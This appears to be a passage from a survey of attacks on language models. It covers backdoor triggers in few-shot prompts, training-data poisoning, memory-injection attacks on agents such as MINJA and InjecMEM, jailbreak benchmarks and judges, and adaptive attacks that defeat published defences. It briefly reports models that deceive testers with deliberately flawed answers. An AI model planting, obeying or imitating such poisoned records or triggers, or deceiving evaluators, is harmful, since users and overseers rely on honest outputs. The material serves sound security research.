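Kandpal and colleagues found that one kind of example, which contained the trigger but kept its true label, made the trigger less effective, presumably because the prompt then contained evidence that the trigger and the label were unrelated. These examples helped less in larger models. A user would also have to know or guess the trigger to write them, and somebody who knew it could delete it from incoming reviews instead.

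Zhao and colleagues tried to counter ICLAttack by adding clean demonstrations to the poisoned prompt. The attack's average success rate on the five OPT models fell from 94% to 84%. Most of the drop came from OPT-30B, where the rate fell from 85% to 53%, while on OPT-6.7B it stayed at 99%. Clean accuracy did not suffer, so the defence has little downside beyond a longer prompt, but it can't be relied on for a particular model without testing.

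*ICLShield* (2025) tries to choose better clean examples. It treats a poisoned prompt as evidence for two competing ideas, the real task and the attacker's rule, much as Wei and colleagues' theory of jailbreaks does with harmful and safe text. It uses the model's confidence in the clean examples and their similarity to the rest of the prompt to pick ones that should shift the balance toward the real task. The paper reports that this did 26% better on average than earlier defences and worked on GPT-4.

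If a website has enough trusted reviews, it is simpler to use only those and discard the suspect file. Adding clean examples makes more sense when the website has few trusted reviews or can't control everything that enters the prompt.

### Whether more capable models resist better

More capable models have been less vulnerable to some of these attacks and more vulnerable to others. GPT-4 was much easier to control with a trigger than GPT-3.5, which Wang and colleagues attribute to GPT-4 being better at following patterns and instructions. But GPT-4 was less affected by altered text. On He and colleagues' five tasks, the three kinds of alteration lowered its accuracy by 9 to 11 points on average, compared with 11 to 14 for GPT-3.5.

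He and colleagues prepared those examples on Llama-2-7B because they had no access to the internals of OpenAI's models. Preparing them on a different model would itself weaken the attack. But examples prepared the same way lowered the accuracy of other open models on film reviews by more than 30 points, compared with 9 to 14 points for GPT-4, so the change of model seems to explain only part of GPT-4's resistance.

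The two results are compatible. A trigger that always appears with the same label is a real pattern in the prompt, so a model that is better at finding patterns is more likely to act on it. Misspellings and stray tokens have no such pattern, and a model that understands text better can still work out what the review means.

Larger models have mostly been more vulnerable to poisoned training examples. In Wan and colleagues' tests with 100 such examples, a model with 3 billion weights made more than twice as many of the mistakes the attacker wanted as one with 770 million. Safety training has not reliably protected models either. *Poison with Style* (2026) poisoned programming models so that they wrote insecure code when a request was in a particular style. In a model with extensive safety training, requests in that style produced insecure code about 60 percentage points more often than other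 requests did, nearly the same gap as in a model with less safety training.

Models that reason in writing before they answer may be harder for an attacker to control. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) examined training data in which only the reasoning, not the final answer, was corrupted. The researchers could plant this poison but had great difficulty making it reliably change the models' final answers. This was partly because reasoning made the models more capable, and partly because a model's final answer does not always follow from its written reasoning.

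That experiment tested poisoning during training, so it doesn't show that a reasoning model would ignore "cf" in a prompt. Most of the figures on poisoned prompts come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, commercial models that are years old, and Jiao and colleagues' 2026 work on single corrupted examples used small open models. The few-shot jailbreak of GPT-5.4 suggests that demonstrations can still sway a much newer model. Repeating DecodingTrust's negative-only test on such a model, with reasoning on and then off, would show whether reasoning helps and would need only 16 short reviews per prompt.

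## Poisoned examples in an agent's memory

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a search engine or a shopping basket. It often collects its own examples as it works, saving records of past tasks, looking up similar ones when a new request arrives and adding them to its prompt. A film website can check its file of sample reviews once and leave it alone, but an agent keeps adding new records, and a bad one can affect answers for as long as it stays in the store.

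### From a stored record to a later answer

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent's memory as a list of past requests, each paired with what the agent did. When a new request arrives, the software finds the most similar stored requests, usually by comparing meanings, and puts their records in the prompt ahead of the new request. The result is an ordinary few-shot prompt, except that the software chose the examples. After the task, the agent decides whether to save the new pair.

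Suppose a grocery shop's assistant retrieves three records of past tasks for each request and uses them as examples in its prompt. A customer asks for decaf coffee, and the assistant wrongly substitutes chicory powder and saves the task. The same thing happens with a second customer. Mira Tolland then asks for a large bag of decaf. The search returns the two decaf records and an ordinary coffee order, because it compares only the requests and doesn't check whether the steps were right. The model follows the majority and puts chicory in Mira's basket. If she doesn't complain, the assistant saves her order too, and the next customer's prompt may contain three bad examples.

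Xiong and colleagues found that the more closely a new request matched one in an agent's memory, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Errors spread this way even without an attacker. An agent that answered questions about medical records got 16.9% right with a fixed set of 100 records in memory and 13.0% when it also saved every task it performed. A driving agent's success rate fell from 40.5% to 32.5%.

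### MINJA: planting records through ordinary requests

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, tested whether an ordinary user could plant misleading records in an agent's memory. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker shares a memory with the victims but can only send requests and read the answers, and can't edit the memory directly or change other people's requests.

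They attacked three agents:

- RAP shops in Webshop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. The attacker wanted requests for one item to lead to another.
- EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions about medical records. The attacker wanted it to swap one patient, or one medication, for another.
- A question-answering agent takes multiple-choice tests. The attacker wanted a wrong answer whenever a certain term appeared.

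Each row of the table averages nine swaps. The planting rate is the share of the attacker's requests that made the agent produce the intended wrong reasoning. The next column gives the share of later test requests that produced the same reasoning. All of these test requests mentioned the targeted item. The last column shows the change in performance on unrelated tasks, in percentage points.

| Agent and model | Planting rate | Later answers changed | Unrelated tasks |
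|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% | −1.5 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% | −0.7 |
| Medical records, patients, GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% | −0.7 |
| Medical records, medications, GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% | 0.0 |
| Question answering, GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% | −10.0 |
| Question answering, GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% | −10.0 |

Planting a poisoned example in an agent's memory is easier than changing a later answer, because the attacker chooses the wording of the request that plants it. The later answer depends on how someone else words their request and on which records the search returns.

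The name of the targeted item works like the trigger word "cf" in the film reviews, except that victims type it themselves. Because the shopping and medical agents did almost as well as before on everything else, a routine check would probably miss the problem. The 10-point drop in question answering is less certain. Dong and colleagues used only ten unrelated questions per swap, and the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are identical on all nine swaps, so one set may have been copied by mistake. They think the drop occurred because the agent retrieved too few clean examples, and its performance improved when it retrieved more.

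### InjecMEM: one interaction

MINJA needs a series of requests, but in *InjecMEM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) allowed the attacker only one. They tested MemoryOS and MemGPT, two systems that store past conversations, mostly with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. The attacker chose a topic, such as health, and tried to make the agent answer later questions about that topic with a fixed, abusive refusal.

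On MemoryOS, the search retrieved the planted record for 46.5% of later questions on the topic. When it did, the agent gave the attacker's reply 76.6% of the time. The overall success rate was therefore 35.6% (0.465 × 0.766), compared with 18.1% on MemGPT. MINJA's average of 76.8% should be compared with the 35.6% rather than the 76.6%, because it covers all later requests, whether or not the search retrieved a planted record.

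The agent also retrieved the planted record less often over time, for 61% of first questions on the topic but only 35% across the first fifty. The attack still worked when Tian and colleagues filled the memory with real people's conversations with ChatGPT. On the first question, it succeeded from start to finish 46% of the time for health and 41% for finance.

An attacker who uses a single interaction needs the weights of the agent's model, or of closely related models, to prepare the input. The table shows how well inputs prepared on some Qwen2.5 models worked on others, counting only cases where the search retrieved the record.

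| Prepared on | 3B | 7B | 7B, fine-tuned | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B only | 0% | 78.4% | 75.6% | 0% |
| 1.5B and 7B | 36.8% | 73.6% | 68.8% | 64.2% |

Fine-tuning an open model therefore gave little protection. The attack transferred much less well to other developers' models, and an input prepared on Qwen and Mistral models never worked on Llama. These results give little reason to think the attack would work on a commercial model whose weights are secret.

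InjecMEM is also less informative than MINJA about learning from examples. MINJA's records show a task done wrongly, and the agent imitates them. InjecMEM's record contains text tuned to force one reply, so it is closer to the tuned strings used in some jailbreaks, delivered here through the agent's memory.

### How realistic the tests are

**Shared memories.** MINJA depends on one user's records appearing in another user's prompt. This is plausible for a hospital's assistant, where staff benefit from each other's past queries. Dong and colleagues also cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting, but that is a weak example because the setting lets OpenAI train on conversations, which is different from retrieving one user's records for another.

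**Genuine records.** In the main MINJA tests, no other user's request concerned the targeted item. In the grocery shop, only the attacker would ever have ordered decaf. As the number of these unrelated requests rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% for swapping patients but barely changed for swapping products (99% to 98%). Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about different patients look alike, which would let genuine records crowd out planted ones.

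Legitimate records about the target may protect much better. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient swap on GPT-4o-mini. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory and about 7% with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient. The rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records instead of three and the attacker sent four requests instead of two. However, they tested only one pair of patients, and their attacker sent fewer requests than the 15 in Dong and colleagues' attack.

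Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital with millions of records would be hard to attack, but the total number of records matters less than the number of honest records about the subject the attacker targets. For example, a shop with a million past orders may have none for a brand it started selling yesterday.

**Confirmation by users.** The shopping agent saved only tasks that its user found satisfactory, yet the planting rate was at least 96%. Confirmation does little to prevent planting because attackers approve their own records. Confirmation could still stop the error from spreading if Mira noticed the chicory and rejected her order.

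*AgentCanary* (2026) tested agents whose memories contained planted risks. Most agents trusted what they retrieved, but Claude Opus 4.6 was much more resistant, so the GPT-4 figures may not apply to every current model.

### Separate memories

Giving each customer a separate memory would block MINJA unless the attacker got into the victim's account. It would also prevent the assistant from learning from other customers' orders.

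Separation doesn't keep out bad content from elsewhere. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, attacked personal assistants using only emails and calendar invitations. Across five memory designs and four models, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted content, and it changed their later behaviour about 60% of the time. The least affected design, ExpeL, stores past tasks as examples, and its rates ranged from 28% to 63%. Torres and colleagues think models treat examples as less authoritative than stored facts. But ExpeL was the most vulnerable design to a standard set of openly malicious instructions, which it followed 92% of the time.

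Private memories can also affect each other indirectly. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies attacks that move between separate assistants through files their users create and share.

### Filters that look for suspicious text

A filter can check each request before the agent saves it, or each record before it enters the prompt. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for the specific kind of swap used against the medical agent. It caught 261 of 270 malicious requests to that agent but none of those to the other two agents. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, the filter caught 53 of 135 malicious requests to the shopping agent, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests in the patient test.

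Three common detectors reduced InjecMEM's overall success rate only from 35.6% to between 27% and 30%. Rejecting text to which a language model assigns low probability stopped the attack completely, but at that setting it also rejected 72% of harmless records.

Plain false statements are even harder to catch. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 of them to a memory of past conversations, making up about 1.2% of its contents. The filter rejected none, and the agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The false statement "you have 15 playlists" is worded like the true one, "you have 20 playlists", so a filter would need to know the answer already. A filter couldn't identify the grocery assistant's chicory record by its wording either, because some customers do want chicory.

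Sunil and colleagues tried giving each record a trust score, with poor results. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the system rejected all 23 candidate records, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 records, all with perfect scores, and 54 of them were malicious.

### Records of origin

Another defence is to save where each record came from and prefer trusted sources. Karunanidhi tested this in a system that ranks records mainly by

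score = w_s · similarity + w_t · trust

Trust was 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside content. An outside record therefore outranks one of the user's own only if its similarity is higher by more than 0.7 · w_t / w_s, which is 0.175 with the default weights (w_s = 0.60 for similarity, w_t = 0.15 for trust). The false statements resembled the expected questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of about 0.32, so the defence had almost no effect.

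Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 widened the margin to 0.544 and raised accuracy under attack from 30% to 47.5%. But when the true answers came from outside sources, the same setting cut accuracy from 86% to 4%, because the system never retrieved those answers. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of the prompt that outside content can fill, which would leave room for both kinds of content, but has not tested this.

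Labels can also get lost when an agent saves summaries instead of full records, as many do. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a summary can drop the suspicious wording and the source while keeping the harmful effect. Its proposed defence keeps the source attached and checks it before the agent acts. *MemLineage* (2026) signs each memory entry cryptographically and tracks which entries it came from, adding less than a millisecond per operation.

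In a shared shop memory, these labels would not distinguish the attacker from Mira, since both are customers. But the shop could still use them to delete everything that came from the attacker's account, including later orders that copied the attacker's entries.

### Review before storage

Checking whether the agent did the task correctly addresses the problem more directly than checking the wording. In tests without an attacker, Xiong and colleagues' medical agent got 13.0% right when it saved everything, 31.4% when a language model chose what to save, and 38.9% with strict review. The strict reviewer stood in for a human and compared each answer with the known correct one, so a real reviewer would probably do worse.

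*MemGuard* (2026) keeps the reviewer's scores with each record and uses them again when retrieving, merging and retiring records. This improved task performance more than filtering once at the start.

Even just saving less to memory helps. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) put invented records of successful past tasks into content that two agents read. Hermes, which saves freely and loads its memory into every session, stored 73% of the records. Of those it stored, 35% influenced a later session, or about 26% of all the records. OpenClaw, which saves less and searches its memory only when it decides to, stored 32%. Of those, 12% influenced a later session, or about 4% of all the records.

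A reviewer can also compare related records and reject any that disagrees with the rest. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), this kind of defence works against a few forged records but fails when consistent forgeries outnumber the honest ones. The grocery assistant's only two decaf records agreed on chicory, so comparing them would not have led a reviewer to reject either.

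Torres and colleagues combined a strict checklist before storage with a second check at retrieval. Average attack success fell below 12% on three of their four models and to 20% on the small Llama model, with little loss in ordinary performance. The attackers didn't know about the checks, so the results don't measure how well the defence would hold against an attacker who wrote emails to pass them.

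## How success is scored: benchmarks and judges

An attack success rate depends on which requests the tester sends and what the judge counts as a success. Nguyen and colleagues translated 50 harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic and two other languages that have little text online, then sent them to three open models. A check for refusal phrases scored 96.0% of these attacks as successes, a trained classifier scored 62.7%, and a language model with a written scoring guide scored 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read the final 50 responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

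### Four benchmarks

A full jailbreak benchmark has a list of requests that a model should refuse, a fixed procedure for collecting responses, a judge, and a rule for turning the judgments into a score. Many published figures come from four benchmarks, not all of which have every part.

AdvBench, from 2023, is mainly a list of requests written by a language model. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of its 520 requests ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model that has learned to refuse this one request gets credit for it 24 times. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests that leading models refused at the time. A person with internet access could answer each one within an hour, which makes responses easier to grade.

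Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, also fixed the length of responses. They had found that length alone could change success rates by up to 30% when responses were judged by checking them for listed refusal phrases, probably because a longer response has more room for such a phrase. They tried to leave out requests that many people would make for innocent reasons, and added 100 that come with background material, such as a profile of an invented voter. In a small check, one of the researchers could find answers on Google to 10 of 20 AdvBench requests, but to none of 20 requests with background material.

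*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request for a plan for a fake charity with a question about businesses that have misused donations. The harmless requests show which models refuse too much. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of them. Researchers who submit an attack may not use the benchmark's judge to develop it, since the attack might then be tuned to fool the judge.

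| Benchmark | Requests | Procedure | Judge | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 | No standard response length | Originally a list of refusal phrases | Usually the share of requests that succeed |
| HarmBench | 510, including 110 with images | Most likely token at each step, 512 tokens | Fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, plus a text-matching check for copyright | Share of attempts that succeed |
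| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful, 100 harmless | Most likely token at each step, 150 tokens | Llama-3-70B with written instructions | Share of requests that succeed, with the number of queries and tokens used |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | Left to the tester | Language model with a scoring guide, or a small fine-tuned model | Average score from 0 to 1 |

AdvBench, StrongREJECT, HarmBench and JailbreakBench were all still in use in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues took their requests from AdvBench and their scoring guide from StrongREJECT. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as a standardized benchmark, and other researchers have recently rescored responses from JailbreakBench.

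### Three kinds of judge

One scoring method uses software to check each response for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. This takes little computation and gives the same result every time. But it counts nonsense and unusually worded refusals as successes, and it counts a response that apologises and then complies as a failure.

**Trained classifiers and language models.** These judges read the response and usually the request too. A classifier has learned from labelled examples, while a general language model follows written instructions. StrongREJECT's instructions ask the model whether the response is a refusal, then ask it to rate how specific and how convincing the response is, from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

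(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and a response rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1)/2, or 0.875.

**Human review.** Researchers check the other two kinds of judge against human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have five people label 1,361 responses.

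Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three experts on 300 responses, including 100 to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The published error rates imply that the experts called 110 responses (37%) harmful. The last column gives the share that each judge would have called harmful, calculated from the same error rates.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Share called harmful |
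|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 42% |

The HarmBench classifier may look worse here than it is. Many of its false alarms came from the 100 harmless examples. It checks whether a response does what the request asked, so it may have flagged helpful answers to harmless questions. An ordinary jailbreak test doesn't contain such questions. Souly and colleagues used only harmful requests and found that the classifier's scores averaged 0.01 above human scores on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for scoring based on refusal phrases.

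Scoring by refusal phrases can also rank attacks wrongly. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, its ranking of jailbreaks correlated at −0.39 with the ranking by people, so the attacks it scored highest tended to rank lower with people. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks often damage a model's abilities. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model whose developers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so a jailbreak could only change the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that did most to stop other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse, and they also lowered GPT-4o's scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

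### One run, three success rates

Suppose an assistant has a rule against giving out bread recipes. A tester writes a prompt that contains examples of the assistant breaking the rule, then asks for 100 different recipes.

| Response | Number | No refusal phrase | Answers the request | Answers it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remarks about bread, no recipe | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
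| Recipe that would fail | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Recipe that works | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Attack success rate** | | **60%** | **35%** | **20%** |

The tester could publish any of the three rates without miscounting a response. The 35% rate measures how often the assistant broke its rule, since even a bad recipe shows that it was willing to. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard for HarmBench, which counts an attempt even if its content is wrong, because otherwise a model could look safe just by being bad at the task. The 20% rate measures how often an attacker would get usable help, and the 60% rate measures neither.

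StrongREJECT's score partly reflects quality, since a vague recipe scores low. But a detailed, convincing recipe that doesn't work could still score close to 1, because the scoring guide doesn't require anyone to check the facts.

### Checking whether the answer would work

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a judge for the strictest of these standards. They count a jailbreak as successful only if the response is relevant to the harmful request, factually correct, in an order that works, and complete enough to act on. Their judge, SEAV, has four stages:

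1. A language model splits the response into steps and keeps the original wording.
2. It searches the web for evidence about each step and marks the step as correct and relevant, correct but irrelevant, or unverified.
3. It sees the steps in shuffled order and works out which ones must come before others, then checks the original order against that list. Shuffling stops it from assuming that the original order was right.
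4. It weighs the evidence and gives a score from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.25 counts as a success.

Wu and colleagues applied SEAV to multi-step responses that four existing datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 26 of 51 from JailbreakBench (51.0%), 17 of 49 from WildGuardMix (34.7%), 15 of 68 from GPTFuzz (22.1%) and none of 77 from JailbreakQR. The samples are small, and the JailbreakBench figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Nobody independently checked whether SEAV or the old label was right in each case. Some of the old labels probably reflect a looser definition of success rather than a mistake.

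SEAV also makes mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 responses from models that had chosen to deceive the user instead of refusing, by writing harmful-sounding answers with deliberate errors. SEAV accepted 42.2% of these as successful jailbreaks. The best of five other judges accepted 57.1%, and one using StrongREJECT's guide accepted 95.5%. (Wu and colleagues did not confirm that every answer was actually wrong.)

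Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with GLM-5 as the judge cut the share of deceptive answers that SEAV accepted from about 42% to 18.2%. That drop of about 24 points is larger than the 15-point gap between SEAV and the best alternative, although the paper describes SEAV's results as stable across the judge models tested.

On 262 responses with human labels, SEAV was right 91.6% of the time and StrongREJECT's guide 92.0%. SEAV's advantage seems limited to answers that sound right but are false. SEAV is also expensive, at about $200 per 1,000 responses. It needs about eight model calls and five web searches per response, while StrongREJECT's guide needs one model call.

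A strict standard can also miss a safety failure. If a model tries to explain how to make a chemical weapon but gets the chemistry wrong, SEAV counts the attack as failed, even though the model should have refused. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using SEAV alongside measures of refusal.

### How often judges are wrong

Chao and colleagues' best judges agreed with experts about 90% of the time, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found much lower accuracy. People labelled 6,642 responses from four open models given HarmBench requests, either unchanged or with one of four attacks. StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge had flagged every response as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance.

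The two results are compatible. The 2026 study labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals that judges easily recognise. Its figures therefore measure accuracy on hard cases, not over a whole test.

Errors on hard cases can still change which attack looks best. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, giving the judge thousands of chances to raise a false alarm. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them made the same mistake.

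Judges can also miss successful attacks. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight language models the same instructions and the same 900 responses to label. The share they labelled compliant ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama-3.1-8B found no compliant responses, yet it agreed with the reference judge 78.0% of the time because most responses were refusals. The small judges often labelled a harmful answer as evasive if it came inside a story or a historical account. A developer who relied on such a judge could conclude that a vulnerable model was safe.

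Bin Safi recommends publishing how many responses the judge put in each category, which requires no extra work and makes this failure easy to see. Even the reference judge may have counted too few responses as compliant. In a weighted sample from the first set, people labelled 27.1% of responses as compliant, while the reference judge labelled 16.5% as compliant.

The size of the error depends on the test. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o marked 150 of 300 responses as unsafe, and people marked 136. The close totals are reassuring, but they could hide errors on individual responses that cancel out.

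### When two success rates are comparable

Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first model's responses, the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, so the published rate is about 46%. On the second model's, it has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, so the published rate is about 60%. A tester who knows both error rates can recover the true rate by subtracting the FPR from the published rate and dividing by TPR − FPR. Because the error rates can differ between models and between types of attack,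 the tester has to measure them separately for each.

Scores also depend on which requests are used. With the same judge and attacks, Bin Safi found that 58.1% of a model's responses to requests from a set called MaliciousInstruct were not refusals, compared with 42.8% for AdvBench. Some lists also include requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

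An attack's measured success rate can depend on how many tries it gets, because many papers count a request as a success if any of several responses succeeds. If each try has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a 1% chance per try becomes 98% over 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a published comparison in which one attack succeeded 89% of the time with 392 tries per request, while GCG succeeded 31% of the time with one try per request.

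Extra tries raise the measured success rate even when the tester doesn't use an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times. With one try per request, none of their three judges found any successes. With 100 tries, the success rate was 100% when judged by checking for refusal phrases, 80% by the classifier, 50% by the language model and 42% by a person's rough reading. Some of the model's refusals were therefore unreliable, but extra tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses has an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such responses.

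A different budget can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for DeepInception, which hides the request in layers of fiction. When Nguyen and colleagues limited both attacks to five responses per request, DeepInception succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five starting points to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. In few-shot attacks, the budget also includes the number of demonstrations.

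Sampling temperature controls how often a model produces less likely tokens. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the success rate for a single try on Llama 2 stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, so at least one of the 49 tries was more likely to succeed.

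They also sent Llama 2 a set of plain requests 50 times each at a very high temperature, and 83% of them succeeded at least once. In an earlier study with the same requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% with about 50 tries, although the two studies used different judges. A paper that gives its jailbreak 50 tries should therefore give the plain request 50 tries too.

The same jailbreaks can succeed at quite different rates when only the system prompt changes, as they did in Wang, Yang and colleagues' experiments. A success rate reported without its system prompt is therefore hard to compare with others.

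Researchers can remove some of these differences afterwards by having a single judge score the saved responses, but this can't make up for attempts that were never run or responses that weren't saved.

### Exact secrets and labels

Leakage and poisoning tests share data more often than complete benchmarks. DecodingTrust is the closest to a common standard, and other researchers have reused its email and conversation tests, but not always with its scoring rules. Many poisoning experiments use the film reviews in SST-2, but with different triggers, models and numbers of altered examples.

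Tests for privacy leaks and poisoned examples are usually simpler to score than tests for harm. If the secret is Mira's hint, "grandmother's canal boat", software can search the answer for those words. If an attacker wants the label "positive", the software only has to compare one word. For copyright, HarmBench similarly compares digital fingerprints of the output with those of the protected text, so an answer counts only if it contains that text. Success rates on these copyright requests were relatively low, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to the stricter standard.

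An exact match still can't distinguish recall from a lucky guess, or a working trigger from a model that nearly always gives the attacker's label. Exact matching can also miss a leak that doesn't use the stored words, such as when the assistant tells a stranger that the hint is about a boat belonging to Mira's gran.

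## What a prompt-based test can and cannot show

If the bookshop assistant gives Mira's hint to a stranger, and does it again when the tester repeats the prompt, the assistant has a weakness. Any number of polite refusals to other prompts can't change that. A pass is weaker evidence, because it covers only the prompts that the tester tried. GPT-4 almost always resisted the In-Context Attack with five demonstrations and usually gave in with twenty. (The failure has to be real. Judges sometimes count harmless answers as successes, so somebody should read the response.)

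### No failures in 300 tries

Suppose a tester sends the assistant 300 prompts, drawn at random and independently from a large collection, and it never fails. If its true failure rate on that collection is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. When no try fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries without a failure.

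A failure rate of 0.1% can still matter, because the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The test with 300 prompts would probably have missed the problem, since the chance of no failures in 300 tries at that rate is 74%.

These figures are averages over prompts. An average of 1% could mean that one prompt in 100 always works, or that every prompt works once in 100 tries. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) therefore treats each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests as having its own refusal probability. It starts from a weak assumption that a model either nearly always refuses a given request or nearly always answers it. Llama 2 doesn't seem to fit that assumption, because it refused 50 plain requests on the first try but answered many of them within 100 tries. Nguyen and colleagues suggest from this result that safety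 training makes unsafe answers less likely without ruling them out.

Neither calculation applies to attackers, because they don't choose prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a million makes the assistant reveal the hint every time. A random sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including such a prompt, and the 1% bound is correct. But somebody who reads each answer and adjusts the next prompt might find one in an afternoon, and could then reuse it as often as they liked.

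### Defences tested only on fixed attacks

Researchers often test a defence on attacks written before the defence existed. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For two defences that rearranged or marked parts of the prompt, as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded, compared with more than 95% of the adaptive ones. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't just exploited the scoring.

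These rates don't measure the danger from an ordinary attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power and did not study how much effort it took to beat each defence, so a defence that lengthened an attack from a minute to a week could still count as broken. But human attackers also did well. More than 500 people joined an online competition and together beat every scenario in it, while the fixed attack beat none.

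*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) reports that results from single messages did not predict results from longer conversations for any of six models. Each single-message defence in that study also made at least one case worse.

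Several promising defences against few-shot attacks have passed only the easier kind of test, in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence. This is true of the warning against many-shot jailbreaking, the refusal placed after the final question and the checklist for an agent's memory.

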